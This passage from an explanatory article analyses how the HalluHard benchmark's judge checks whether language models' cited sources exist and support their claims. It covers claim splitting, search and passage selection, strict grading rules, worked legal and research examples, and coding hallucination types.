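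In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) make the same objection to claims that keep their qualifying details. One example gives France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, a strict scorer gives no credit for the rest. TriQua separates the core statement from its qualifiers and scores each part. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, its scores were closer to human scores than those from marking each claim as a whole.

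TriQua improved only slightly on VeriScore, an existing method that marks such claims whole. With the largest Qwen model tested, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.873 for TriQua and 0.858 for VeriScore. A correlation of 1 would mean that the method ranked the biographies in the same order as the human annotators. The comparison also favours TriQua, because the human scores were also shares of single facts. Marking claims whole can therefore make individual verdicts harsh and still rank texts in nearly the same order.

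The score depends on how the text is divided into facts. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied several methods to the same biographies written by 12 language models. Depending on the method, the average number of facts per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average FActScore from 24.1 to 35.3 percent. The lowest score came from a method based on grammatical analysis, which often garbled the text, so the original sentences supported only 86 percent of the facts it produced. The other methods scored between 33.0 and 35.3 percent, and the ones that produced the fewest and the most facts both scored 33.0. In this experiment, badly formed facts therefore distorted the score more than the number of facts did.

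Metropolitansky and Larson found even larger differences in the number of claims. Four extraction methods produced between 7,420 and 27,717 claims from the same set of Microsoft Copilot answers. The method with the fewest claims captured only 56.1 percent of the checkable information, while about 11 percent of the claims from the method with the most did not follow from the text. They also note that splitting "lacks a clear endpoint". A sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split into one claim for each state, but also further, into claims such as "California exists". HalluHard avoids this difficulty by using the citation to mark where a claim begins and ends.

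### Whether splitting improves the verdicts

Splitting statements into finer claims allows partial credit but does not always make verdicts more accurate. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) notes that some studies report improvements from splitting and others report declines. In *MiniCheck* (2024), claims typically contained two to four facts, and checking these separately barely changed GPT-4's performance but multiplied the time and cost by two to four. That would be a considerable expense for a benchmark that already judges over a thousand claims per model in each domain with citations.

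Whether splitting a claim helps depends partly on the evidence supplied with each part. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised the F1 score on one dataset by 0.06 when each part had its own evidence, but barely raised it when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, splitting without matched evidence lowered the score by 0.07. If HalluHard divided its claims further, the judge would need to find the right passage for each assertion, even though all of them cite the same document.

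The best size for a claim also depends on the model that checks it. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) define a claim's atomicity as log₂ of the number of facts in it, so a claim with two facts has atomicity 1. One of their checkers, a 7-billion-parameter model that could retrieve evidence, was most confident at atomicity 1. They tested only small models, so the best size for GPT-5-mini may be different.

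If a claim is left whole, however, a judge may find support for one part and overlook the rest. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists this among its recurring errors. The model treated statements with several parts as one unit and accepted them on partial evidence. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a scientific claim that the checker judged correctly only after the claim was split into three parts, which isolated the decisive one.

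Compound claims can raise HalluHard's hallucination rates when the judge marks an otherwise accurate claim as hallucinated because of one unsupported detail, and lower them when the judge misses such a detail. The increase is probably larger, because it occurs whenever the judge follows its instructions, while the decrease requires the judge to make a mistake.

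## How the judge finds and reads the evidence

HalluHard's judge starts with a claim and the name of a source, and must find that source before comparing the two. Fan and colleagues adapted their search procedure from SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024. SAFE relies on snippets, the short excerpts a search engine shows under each result. HalluHard also searches several times, but then downloads documents and passes parts of their text to the judge.

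### How SAFE checks a fact

SAFE splits an answer into single facts and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, it replaces "the film" in "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" with the film's title. SAFE then drops any facts unrelated to the user's question. For each remaining fact, a language model writes a Google query and sends it through Serper, a service that supplies Google results to other software. The model reads the snippets in the results and writes another query, up to five in all. Finally, it decides whether the snippets support the fact.

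*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of SAFE marking a true statement as unsupported because the snippets lacked the evidence. The statement was that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays, which several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support. The snippets gave his date of birth, called him an actor, comedian and theatre director, and listed films and television programmes, but did not mention any plays he had acted in.

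Another true statement was that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. SAFE's searches kept returning the same text, which listed "75 wins & 50 nominations" just before the words "Academy Awards". SAFE misread this as 50 Academy Award nominations and rejected the statement. Zhao and colleagues' own method searched only once, but it kept five results instead of SAFE's three and included their titles. One was a Wikipedia snippet with the correct number. The error therefore came more from SAFE's searches repeatedly finding the same snippets than from the use of snippets.

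Snippets can also make a false statement look supported. Google sometimes adds the word "Missing" to a result, followed by the query words that the page lacks. A snippet about Gasalla can therefore contain the words "career plays" because they are not on the page. Zhao and colleagues delete these notes from their search results because the notes often led to unsupported facts being accepted. A snippet may also break off too early. Suppose *Harlow v. Penn*, the invented ruling on late deposits, gives the tenant's argument that the landlord owes double, then rejects it two pages later. A snippet with only the argument would seem to confirm a claim that the ruling contradicts.

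The model that reads the evidence partly determines which error is more common. In *DeepSciVerify*, Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) gave four models scientific claims with only the abstract of a cited paper. GPT-5.4 was too cautious, answering "not enough information" for 33 percent of the claims that the abstract supported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was too generous, accepting 34 percent of the claims for which the abstract did not contain enough information. The test did not include GPT-5-mini, the model that HalluHard's judge uses, so it does not show which error that judge would make more often.

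Models that use search to write answers also do worse with snippets. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports unfaithful citations in 6.4 percent of cases when models read only snippets, and in 2.3 percent when they opened a page and cited it. The comparison pools seven model configurations, which answered between 2.6 and 76.0 percent of questions without opening a page, so part of the gap may come from differences between the models rather than from reading more.

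### Searching for the cited document

HalluHard's search runs in a loop:

1. A language model called the planner writes a search query for the claim.
2. The search returns five candidate sources.
3. The software downloads the full text of some of them, typically up to two web pages and one PDF.
4. The planner either stops or writes a better query, for at most five rounds.

For the claim about *Harlow v. Penn*, the first query might contain the case's name and citation. If the search returns only an article on tenancy law that mentions the case, the next query can target the court's opinion. At three documents a round, the software could download about 15 for one claim. Stopping early saves time and may improve the verdict, since Zhao and colleagues found that extra searches often produced duplicates and distracting material.

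For legal claims, the judge's instructions recommend official court websites and official statute collections, with databases such as CourtListener and Justia as secondary confirmation. They also allow the judge to compare a claim with an "authoritative summary" of a ruling instead of the ruling itself. This lets the judge check more claims, but it then relies on the summary being accurate.

*LongSearchEval* (2026) lets its verifier read only the pages at the web addresses an answer cites, and the verifier may not search for a replacement if an address doesn't work. This prevents a claim from passing because of a document the model never cited. The rule would not suit most of HalluHard's tests, because a model without web search cites rulings, books and articles from memory, often without a web address. However, a general search for a ruling also returns blog posts and later cases that discuss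 it, so HalluHard's judge has to work out which text belongs to the cited source.

When target models have web search, the judge must be able to open the pages they cite. It could not open the links that Google's Vertex AI Search returned for Gemini, so Fan and colleagues left Gemini with search out of the benchmark. The judge can also read research papers as PDFs, which the target models could not open directly from the links they found. A target model may therefore have seen only the abstract of a paper that the judge can check in full.

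### Choosing about 1,500 words

The downloaded documents may be far longer than the judge needs, so HalluHard's software cuts the text into blocks, ranks them by how closely they match the claim, and passes about 1,500 words to the judge.

The ranking uses an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, even if they share few words. If *c* is the vector for the claim and *p* the vector for a passage, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

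similarity(*c*, *p*) = (*c* · *p*) / (‖*c*‖ ‖*p*‖).

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if each text had only two numbers, a claim with the vector (3, 4) would have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 to a passage with the vector (4, 3), and 0 to one with the vector (−4, 3).

Sadeghi and colleagues use the same embedding model as HalluHard, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Their results suggest that the choice of passages matters as much as access to the full text. Their system first checks a claim against the abstract and turns to the full paper only if the abstract does not settle it. It gave the right verdict on 86.7 percent of test claims when the embedding model chose the passages, but on only 83.3 percent when GPT-5.4 chose them. GPT-4 scored 82.2 percent with abstracts alone. The system accepted too many claims when GPT-5.4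 chose the passages, probably because those passages were on the right subject but did not prove the claim. The test had only 91 claims, so the gap between the two selection methods is about three claims.

Their system also gives its model more to read, up to two blocks of 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). That is roughly 7,500 words, five times HalluHard's allowance of about 1,500, which would cover almost a fifth of an 8,000-word article but only 1.5 percent of a 100,000-word book.

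*VeriFact* (2025) also downloads whole pages, but scores their paragraphs with a cross-encoder, a model that reads the search query and a paragraph together instead of turning each into a vector separately. It keeps the five best passages. A cross-encoder can pick up connections that separate vectors lose, but it is slower because it must process each query-paragraph pair.

A passage can match a claim's subject closely without supporting it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) addresses this problem in legal citations by giving the verifier the specific page cited and instructing it not to accept a citation merely because the case is about the right topic. HalluHard also asks target models for exact pages, but its similarity ranking can select passages from anywhere in a ruling. This can help the judge find support for a claim when the page number is wrong, but it may also leave the judge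 without the page it needs to check.

### The leptoquark claim

An example in the *HalluHard* appendix shows how full text can change a verdict. A target model cited a 2016 review of leptoquarks by Doršner and colleagues for the claim that certain leptoquarks contribute to the rare decay of a particle called the Bₛ meson into two muons. According to the claim, they contribute either through a direct exchange of particles ("tree level") or through loops of short-lived intermediate particles.

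SAFE rejected the claim. Its search snippets showed only that the source was a general review of leptoquark physics, and it wrote in its explanation that "full text was not retrieved". HalluHard's judge found that the review discusses both kinds of contribution to the decay and accepted the claim. Fan and colleagues count this verdict as correct. The claim was about one technical result in a broad review, and a search snippet is unlikely to include that result.

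However, reading the full text explains only part of HalluHard's advantage over SAFE. Fan and colleagues examined the research claims where their judge was right about the content and SAFE was wrong. In half of these cases, SAFE had too little context. In the rest, the two judges differed in how strictly they treated terminology. The HalluHard judge's explanation for the leptoquark claim gives no page number or quotation, so anyone checking the verdict has to find the passage again.

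### Claims that remain undecided

If the judge cannot decide a claim from the selected passages, HalluHard sends the claim to a language model that searches the web itself. This second search may find a source that the planner's queries missed.

It also means that not all verdicts rest on the same kind of evidence. Fan and colleagues say their judge outperforms an OpenAI model with web search mainly because their judge can fetch full texts. But the claims most likely to need the second search are probably those whose sources are hardest to get in full, and the judge loses much of its advantage on these claims.

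### What the search can still miss

In a manual check of legal verdicts, the judge's errors about whether a reference was real came most often from searches that had not returned enough evidence. One target model cited *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice* as 339 F.3d 388, which means page 388 of volume 339 in a series of federal court reports. The judge found the opinion on the website FindLaw but could not confirm the volume and page numbers, so it rejected the reference. A human annotator found that the citation was correct.

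A specialised database would probably have helped. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes a system that looks up such citations directly in CourtListener and tries a broader search only if that fails. It can then download the opinion and search it for quoted text.

Paywalls are a bigger problem for research papers. Sadeghi and colleagues tried to obtain 412 cited papers through scholarly databases, open repositories and web search. They got the full text of 333, or 80.8 percent, and only the abstract of another 74. HalluHard's research questions cover many subjects, and models may cite old articles or books in their answers, so its judge could well get the full text less often.

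A website that blocks the judge completely counts as a technical problem, but a paywalled article often has a public page with its abstract, which opens normally. The judge may then have only the abstract as evidence. Because its instructions require full support, it may reject a true claim about a detail that appears only in the article itself.

Books can be even harder to check because many are not freely available online in full. When the judge rejected the claim about Carol Dweck's 2006 book, it wrote that the sample prompts "are not explicit in Dweck (2006)". Its explanation does not make clear whether it had read the book's text or only summaries and excerpts. Even if the whole book were available, the judge could not establish from 1,500 words of it that the prompts appear nowhere in the book.

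The same problem affects other negative verdicts. A single passage can show that a source supports a claim, but when the judge finds no support in the selected passages, it has to assume that any supporting passage would have been selected. This assumption is weakest for claims with several assertions, because the support may be scattered across the document. Missing evidence therefore probably raises HalluHard's hallucination rates more often than it lowers them. The main exception is when the judge relies on a secondary source that misreports the cited work, since it can then accept a false claim.

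This bias may also favour models that search the web, because they tend to cite online sources, while models without search may cite paywalled articles and books from memory. Some of the improvement that comes with search could therefore reflect sources that are easier to check. Among models with search, Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources and GPT more research papers. They think this probably explains the difference in how often the cited content failed to support the models' claims.

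The evidence can also change between runs. *PASS-FC* (2025) notes that Google results may change over time, so the same claim could get a different verdict a year later. *LongSearchEval* reduces this problem by saving the pages it reads and reusing them. According to the software entry for *HalluHard*, the public code supports several models and lets users change settings from the command line, so anyone comparing a new score with published ones should check that the judge's settings match.

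### Cost and running time

Fan and colleagues compared the cost of different judges on 10 answers containing about 120 claims. Their judge took roughly as long as OpenAI's web-search judge but cost about a third as much. The search calls cost $0.11, or less than a tenth of a cent per claim. At that rate, the searches for the maximum of 4,500 claims per target model would cost about $4, not including the language models' charges.

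SAFE is expensive partly because it checks every relevant fact in an answer. Zhao and colleagues estimated that it costs $0.49 per answer and takes almost 29 minutes if it checks the facts one after another. The biographies in their human evaluation contained 44 facts on average, so at five searches per fact, one biography would take about 220 searches. HalluHard's planner is also limited to five searches per claim, but it runs at most 25 per answer because HalluHard judges no more than five claims. Much of the saving therefore comes from checking fewer claims.

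Other systems save money by searching for fewer claims or reading fewer full papers. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact uses a model's confidence to decide which claims need a search, then checks those against longer passages from documents. Skipping searches this way would be risky for HalluHard, because a judge working from memory could make the same kind of citation error as the model it is judging. Sadeghi and colleagues' system settled 67 percent of claims from abstracts alone and consulted full papers only for the rest. HalluHard would probably save less by starting with abstracts, since its questions ask for specific details that abstracts often leave out.

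## Whether the source exists and supports the claim

The judge applies two tests to each claim, using the passages selected for it. Reference grounding tests whether the cited source exists and matches the details given for it. Content grounding tests whether that source fully supports the statement attributed to it. *HalluHard* includes the judge's instructions for legal claims in its appendix and describes those for research and medical claims as similar.

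The judge follows a fixed order:

1. It checks whether the item is an abstention, such as "I would need to check what this case decided." If so, it stops there, and the item is not a hallucination.
2. It looks for the source and compares the citation with what it finds.
3. If the citation matches, it compares the statement with the text of the source.

The judge answers each test with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" (not applicable) and a short explanation. It also returns the source's name as it appears in the answer, and a yes or no each for hallucination and abstention.

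HalluHard's rule on abstention is more lenient than the one in SimpleQA, a benchmark of short questions. SimpleQA includes a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. If a model names Weghorst but adds that it thinks Virgil van Dijk scored too and isn't sure, Wei and colleagues count the response as incorrect because the addition contradicts the correct answer, even though it is hedged. If a model says it is unsure what a source contains, HalluHard's judge counts that as an abstention, even if the model's guess is wrong.

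### An exact match for the reference

A citation passes the reference test only if the source exists online and every detail matches a real record. For a court ruling, the details include the parties' names and their order, the volume and abbreviation of the law report, the first page, any pinpoint page, the court, the year and the docket number (the court's own file number). For a statute, they include the jurisdiction, the code, the section and subsection, and the edition. For articles and books, they are the author, title, publication, year, volume, issue and pages.

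The judge checks only the details that a citation contains. It doesn't penalize an answer for leaving out a docket number, but a wrong number makes the reference fail. The reference also fails if the judge cannot verify one of the details, if two details contradict each other, or if several sources fit and nothing identifies which one is meant. If a detail contains a typo, the judge can note the likely correction, but the result is still "No".

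To illustrate these rules, suppose the correct citation for *Harlow v. Penn*, the invented ruling on tenants' deposits, is 12 Westm. 301 (1994), the ruling ends on page 309, and no other case has the same name.

| Citation in the answer | Reference test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Harlow v. Penn*, 12 Westm. 301, 305 (1994) | Yes | Every detail matches. |
| *Harlow v. Penn*, 12 Westm. 301, 305 (1995) | No | The year is wrong. |
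| *Harlow v. Penn*, 21 Westm. 301, 305 (1994) | No | The volume number has its digits swapped. |
| *Harlow v. Penn*, 12 Westm. 301, 350 (1994) | No | The ruling has no page 350. |
| *Penn v. Harlow*, 12 Westm. 301, 305 (1994) | No | The parties are in the wrong order. |
| *Harlow v. Penn* | Yes | The name identifies one ruling, and there is nothing else to check. |

A bare name can pass because the judge has a separate rule for incomplete citations. It accepts a reference if the details provided, such as a name or a web address, identify exactly one source. A short citation therefore has fewer details that could be wrong, though it fails if it is ambiguous. If a model gets each detail right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 87 percent of its citations with seven details would pass, compared with about 94 percent of those with three. Pinpoint citations, which HalluHard's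 legal instructions require, are therefore more likely to fail than names alone.

Checking for an exact match still takes some judgment. Lawyers routinely shorten "United States Department of Justice" to "U.S. Dep't of Justice", and a company's name may have an apostrophe in the text of a ruling but not in the ruling's title. The instructions have no rule for such harmless variants, so the judge has to recognise them as the same name.

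Broken links are a more serious gap. If a technical problem prevents the judge from checking a source, both tests end in "N/A" and the claim is not counted as a hallucination. The instructions list error 404 ("page not found") as one of these problems. But an invented web address usually produces the same error, so a made-up link could avoid the hallucination verdict that a made-up ruling would receive. The judge must also search the web and may fail the reference if it finds nothing, but the instructions do not specify which rule takes priority.

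### Full support for the statement

The content test passes only if the source supports everything the answer attributes to it. The judge may not infer anything the source does not state or "round up" a partial match to a full one. A paraphrase passes if it is clearly equivalent to the source and adds no detail or certainty.

Suppose that *Harlow v. Penn* says a landlord who returns a deposit late "loses any right to keep it", and that a court may order the landlord to pay double. A claim that the landlord forfeits the deposit would pass, because it states the same rule in other words. A claim that the landlord must pay double would fail, because the ruling allows a court to order this but doesn't require it. If a claim says that the landlord forfeits the deposit and pays the tenant's legal costs, the whole claim fails even though the first part is correct, because the ruling doesn't mention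 legal costs.

The result is "No" if the source contradicts a statement, doesn't address it or supports only part of it, but the explanation can specify which of these applies.

### One verdict from two tests

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either the reference test or the content test. If it fails the reference test, the judge must also fail it on the content test, explaining that it cannot attribute the content to a verified source.

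If *R* is the result of the reference test and *C* the result of the content test, the verdict rule is

hallucination = (*R* = No) or (*C* = No).

Under the dependency rule, a claim that fails the reference test (*R* = No) also fails the content test (*C* = No), so a claim is a hallucination exactly when *C* = No. The content failure rate in *HalluHard* is far higher than the reference failure rate, but if the judge follows its instructions, it includes every claim whose reference failed.

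The table shows the combinations that the instructions allow. The cases from Westmark are invented.

| Reference | Content | Hallucination? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The 2016 review discusses both of the leptoquark effects that the answer attributes to it. |
| Yes | No | Yes | An answer cites the real SimpleQA paper but says that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. |
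| No | No, automatically | Yes | An answer gives the wrong year for *Harlow v. Penn*. |
| Yes | N/A | No | An answer names *Ortiz v. Lane* but attributes nothing to it. |
| N/A | N/A | No | The website with the ruling blocks the judge. |
| N/A | N/A | No (abstention) | An answer says that *Cole v. Marsh* may apply but that this needs checking. |

The extractor should already have removed the claims about *Ortiz v. Lane* and *Cole v. Marsh*, so these rows mostly catch its mistakes.

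The judge cannot mark a reference as failed and its content as supported. A careful reader would reach that verdict if an answer described *Harlow v. Penn* correctly but gave the wrong year. The judge instead marks the content as failed without comparing it with the ruling, so its verdict doesn't show whether the description was right.

### Two good citations that failed

The judge rejected a citation of Heller and Hollabaugh's physics education article *Teaching Problem Solving Through Cooperative Grouping. Part 2* (1992) over one page number. The citation gave the last page as 644, but according to the judge, "publisher/PDF records" list it as 645.

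However, ComPADRE, an online library of physics teaching materials, lists the article's pages as 637 to 644. Carleton College's catalogue of teaching resources gives the same pages for Heller and Hollabaugh (1992). The two catalogues may have copied the page numbers from the same place, and the printed article may well run onto page 645. But the target model's citation matched real records, as the instructions require. It was probably also grounded in HalluHard's sense of the word, since a model that had seen such a record in training would have learned 644.

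The instructions don't cover records that disagree. When Wei and colleagues looked for faulty questions in SimpleQA, they found that one common cause was reputable sources contradicting each other, for instance about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. They had required sources from at least two different websites for each question. If HalluHard's judge had been required to check a second record before rejecting a page number, it might have found one that agreed with the target model.

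The other citation was to *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a ruling of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Arnulfo Chapa, a federal prisoner, gave prison staff two boxes of belongings before a transfer, got only one back, and sued the government. Federal law bars such claims when a "law enforcement officer" has detained the property, and the court held that prison employees count as law enforcement officers.

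The target model cited the ruling as 339 F.3d 388 and referred specifically to pages 390 and 391. The judge found FindLaw's copy of the ruling, *Chapa v. United States Department of Justice*, but could not confirm these numbers from it. The copy includes the full text, court, date and docket number, but not the volume and page numbers of the printed law report.

The numbers were available elsewhere, in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, filed in July 2004 against another prisoner's appeal. The brief cites *Chapa* as 339 F.3d 388, and cites page 390 for the same discussion of law enforcement officers. The target model's citation was therefore correct, including the page number.

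The judge had the right court opinion and could have compared the statement with its text, but the dependency rule prevented this because one unconfirmed detail had already failed the reference. If the target model had cited the case less precisely, giving only the names, the court and the year, the FindLaw page would probably have been enough to confirm the reference.

In both cases, the judge marked a detail as the target model's error because it could not confirm the detail or because one record contradicted it. This rule makes sense for an invented ruling, which no search can find, but it makes less sense when the judge has found the source and lacks only a page number. A separate result for "source found, detail unconfirmed" would have kept both claims from being counted as hallucinations until the judge had read the text.

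### Three statements that went beyond their sources

The claim about SimpleQA has three parts: its questions are challenging, they cover diverse topics, and they cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper supports the first two. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong, and the topics include science, politics, art, sport and television.

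The third assertion contradicts Wei and colleagues' requirement that answers stay the same over time. For example, a question about a character's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season. A second person checked whether each answer was timeless, and the team removed the questions that failed. Almost a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, but this doesn't support the claim, because "time-sensitive" normally describes facts that change, and a date in the past does not.

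This claim is also a good test of whether a judge reads carefully. The SimpleQA paper mentions "fast-changing knowledge" in a sentence about a different benchmark, FreshQA. A search for the passages closest to the claim could easily select that sentence, and a careless judge could take it as support.

Even a lenient grader should reject the SimpleQA claim. The claim about Carol Dweck's 2006 book is harder to grade, because the book does not contradict it. HalluHard's judge failed the claim because it did not find the sample questions for physics students, such as "What principle applies here?", in the book.

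Fan and colleagues also gave this claim to an OpenAI model with web search, which accepted it. Both judges found that Dweck treats struggle as a normal part of learning and values effort and persistence, but they disagreed about what the citation covered. The OpenAI model treated the questions as teaching examples that fit Dweck's advice, while HalluHard's judge required the book to contain them.

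HalluHard's judge was right under the published rules to reject the claim, because it was more specific than its source. Fan and colleagues list this verdict among the judge's failures because the human annotators had accepted the claim. The annotators evidently applied a looser standard than the published rules, which makes this "error" hard to interpret.

The judge made the opposite mistake with the trademark ruling about "Fish-Fri", a coating for fried fish. US trademark law distinguishes descriptive names, which state what a product is or does, from suggestive names, which require some imagination. A suggestive name is protected automatically, but a descriptive name is protected only once the public associates it with a particular producer's goods. The target model cited the ruling as support for a general rule about when a pun or double entendre leaves a name merely descriptive.

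No such rule appears in Judge Goldberg's 1983 opinion in *Zatarains, Inc. v. Oak Grove Smokehouse, Inc.* The court applied four tests to the name:

- what the dictionary gives as the meaning of "fish fry"
- whether a buyer needs imagination to work out what the product is
- whether competitors are likely to need the same words
- whether competitors already use them

All four pointed to a descriptive name. The closest match to the target model's rule is a footnote stating that misspelling "fish fry" does not make the name protectable. The footnote is about spelling, not double meanings.

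HalluHard's judge accepted the claim anyway. It wrote that wordplay did not help a name whose "primary commercial impression" describes the product, although the court did not use that phrase. It seems to have inferred a broader principle from the footnote and the result of the case, which is the kind of inference its instructions forbid. The opinion contains no rule about wordplay, but Goldberg fills it with jokes about fish, which may have made the mistake easier.

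The judge was stricter than the annotators about Dweck and more lenient about the trademark ruling. Fan and colleagues report both patterns, and the instructions can't fully prevent them because "clearly equivalent" is a matter of degree. A judge that has found the right topic in the right source may too readily treat the claim as equivalent to the source text.

### Whether such strict rules make sense

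A citation to a real article with one wrong page number gets the same verdict as a citation to a court ruling that never existed. A reader given the wrong last page will still find Heller and Hollabaugh's article easily, but a lawyer who relies on an invented ruling has no authority for the point and may cite the ruling in court. Because the hallucination rate counts both errors, it doesn't show how many of each a model makes.

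One argument for strict rules is that they make grading repeatable. Without them, the results depend on how careful and how generous each grader is. Some of the disagreements between HalluHard's two annotators about references arose because one of them forgot to check a detail. Most of the others concerned citations with only an author and a year, for which one annotator settled on a plausible work and the other did not. Failing every ambiguous citation removes this choice. Doing so did little harm in these disputed cases, because both annotators agreed that the sources did not support the claims anyway. But it can change the verdict in other cases, because the judge also rejected some references that both annotators considered clear enough.

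Small errors in legal citations can also mislead. In the statute in Chapa's case, section 2680 of title 28 of the United States Code, subsection (c) deals with property that officers have detained. Subsection (h) deals with other claims and has its own definition of a law enforcement officer. An answer that cites (h) instead of (c) is wrong by one letter, but it sends the reader to a different rule.

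The year in a citation can matter just as much. Subsection (c) covered "goods or merchandise" until April 2000, when Congress added "other property". The Department of Justice argued in its 2004 brief that this change explained a conflict between the courts. The courts that had limited the rule to tax and customs officers were all interpreting the old version, while every appeals court known to have considered the new one had extended it to other officers. A citation to the 1994 edition would look almost identical to the right one but could lead a lawyer to the wrong conclusion.

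These reasons justify fixed rules, but not a single grade. A fixed list could classify a wrong section, volume or first page as a major error, because a reader needs these details to find the source, and a wrong last page as a minor one. Two graders would apply that list as consistently as HalluHard's rule. The judge's explanations already include the details that failed, so researchers could sort old verdicts this way. They would still have to run the content test on every claim with a minor error, because the judge skipped that test under the dependency rule.

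Combining the grades into one score would be harder. Wei and colleagues discuss a similar problem with SimpleQA, where a score could give one point for a correct answer, none for a question the model does not attempt, and minus *p* points for a wrong answer. With *p* = 9, a model would need to get more than 90 percent of its attempts right to score above zero. They call the choice of *p* "somewhat arbitrary", and deciding that a wrong page counts for, say, a tenth of an invented case would be similarly arbitrary. Reporting minor and major errors separately avoids that decision.

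Requiring full support is easier to defend than requiring perfect page numbers, because a statement that is two-thirds right can still mislead. Someone who wants to test whether a model is up to date might choose SimpleQA because of the claim about time-sensitive knowledge. It would be the wrong benchmark, even though the other two assertions in the sentence were correct.

But the rule also catches additions that can be harmless, depending on how the reader uses them, such as the sample questions in the Dweck claim. A teacher looking for lesson ideas loses nothing if the questions are not in the book, but a student who credits them to Dweck in an essay makes a false attribution. HalluHard's judge has no information about the reader, and in a benchmark about sources it is reasonable to assume that the reader will rely on the citation.

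The two annotators disagreed about content mainly because one wanted the claim's specific terms to appear in the source, while the other accepted the same idea in different words. HalluHard's instructions allow a paraphrase if it is clearly equivalent, but Fan and colleagues found that the judge sometimes required the exact terms.

### How medical studies grade citations

Medical researchers have built similar tests that make different distinctions. One of them, SourceCheckup, automatically splits each medical response into statements and checks whether the cited sources support them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied it to seven models in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, with 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

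They report that, in the same set of answers from GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support and nearly half of the responses contained something their sources did not fully support. HalluHard's rate for cited claims is more comparable to the 30 percent figure, because it counts claims rather than whole answers.

The two figures also suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the responses. If each statement independently had a 30 percent chance of being unsupported, a response with two statements would be fully supported with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and one with five statements with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. In fact, slightly more than half of the responses were fully supported, so the unsupported statements must have been concentrated unless the responses were very short. They probably were not, since 58,000 pairs across seven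 models and 800 questions is about ten pairs per response. The share of unsupported statements does not measure this concentration, which matters to a patient or doctor who reads one response at a time.

SourceCheckup's results also suggest that experts find it difficult to judge whether a source supports a statement. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88 percent of the time. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, this was more often than the doctors agreed with one another. If trained readers differ this much about medical sources, HalluHard's unusual rules are not the only cause of the disputes over its claims.

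Some studies test only whether the source exists. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave 150 prompts to OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches the medical literature for doctors, and checked all 4,979 citations it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts.

This is an excellent result, but it covers only half of HalluHard's procedure. Lotan and colleagues state that they did not assess whether the references support the tool's clinical claims. A tool could pass their test and still cite a real trial for a dose that the trial never used. Their study does distinguish attribution errors from fabrication, whereas under HalluHard's rules a misspelled author and an invented trial would both be failed references.

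Content could also be graded more finely. When Sadeghi and colleagues tested scientific claims against abstracts, a model could answer "not enough information" as well as support or contradiction. AIth this third grade, HalluHard could separate the SimpleQA claim, which its source contradicts, from the Dweck claim, which its source apparently doesn't address. The grade would also help when the judge has read only part of a source, because 1,500 words from a long book are often not enough to settle whether the book supports a claim. But if such claims no longer counted as hallucinations, target models could benefit from citing sources that are hard to obtain. An answer full of references to rare books would score better than one that cited open articles and got a few details wrong.

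## How coding answers are judged

HalluHard needs a different procedure for coding answers because code seldom cites sources. For example, a line that imports a library does not cite the library's manual, so the judge has no citation to follow.

Fan and colleagues give the judge, GPT-5-mini with web search, the whole answer because checking each function call on its own would also cause errors. For example, an answer might define a function called `clean_lease_dates` in its first lines and use it in its last. A web search for the call alone would find nothing, so the judge could mistake a valid function for an invented one.

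This solves the problem only within a single answer. The coding prompt in the appendix of *HalluHard* has a slot for the text of one answer, but none for the user's question or the earlier turns. If the third answer calls a function that the first one defined, the judge may not find the definition. Such mistakes would raise the hallucination rate in later turns. But coding rates fall over the three turns, so the effect is probably not large.

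### Three kinds of error

The judge looks for three types of hallucination. The examples come from *HalluHard*.

| Type | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | `pip install pandas-pro==9.4.1` | The package is made up. |
| Installation | `apt-get install python3-anthropic-cli` | The operating system has no package with this name. |
| Import | `import torchlite` | The package is made up. |
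| Import | `from numpy import dataframe` | NumPy is real but does not provide `dataframe`. |
| Function call | `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")` | pandas is real but has no such function. |
| Function call | `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)` | The function is real but does not accept this argument. |

An installation command for a real package also counts as a hallucination if it asks for a version that was never released.

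The judge's prompt covers more errors than these definitions do. Under function usage, it also lists "incorrect claims about behavior". This would include an answer stating that Python's `sorted()` changes a list in place, when it actually returns a new list. The definition in the paper's main text would not cover this error, because the function exists and the call works. The prompt also includes "incorrect install instructions", which could cover a faulty command for a real package.

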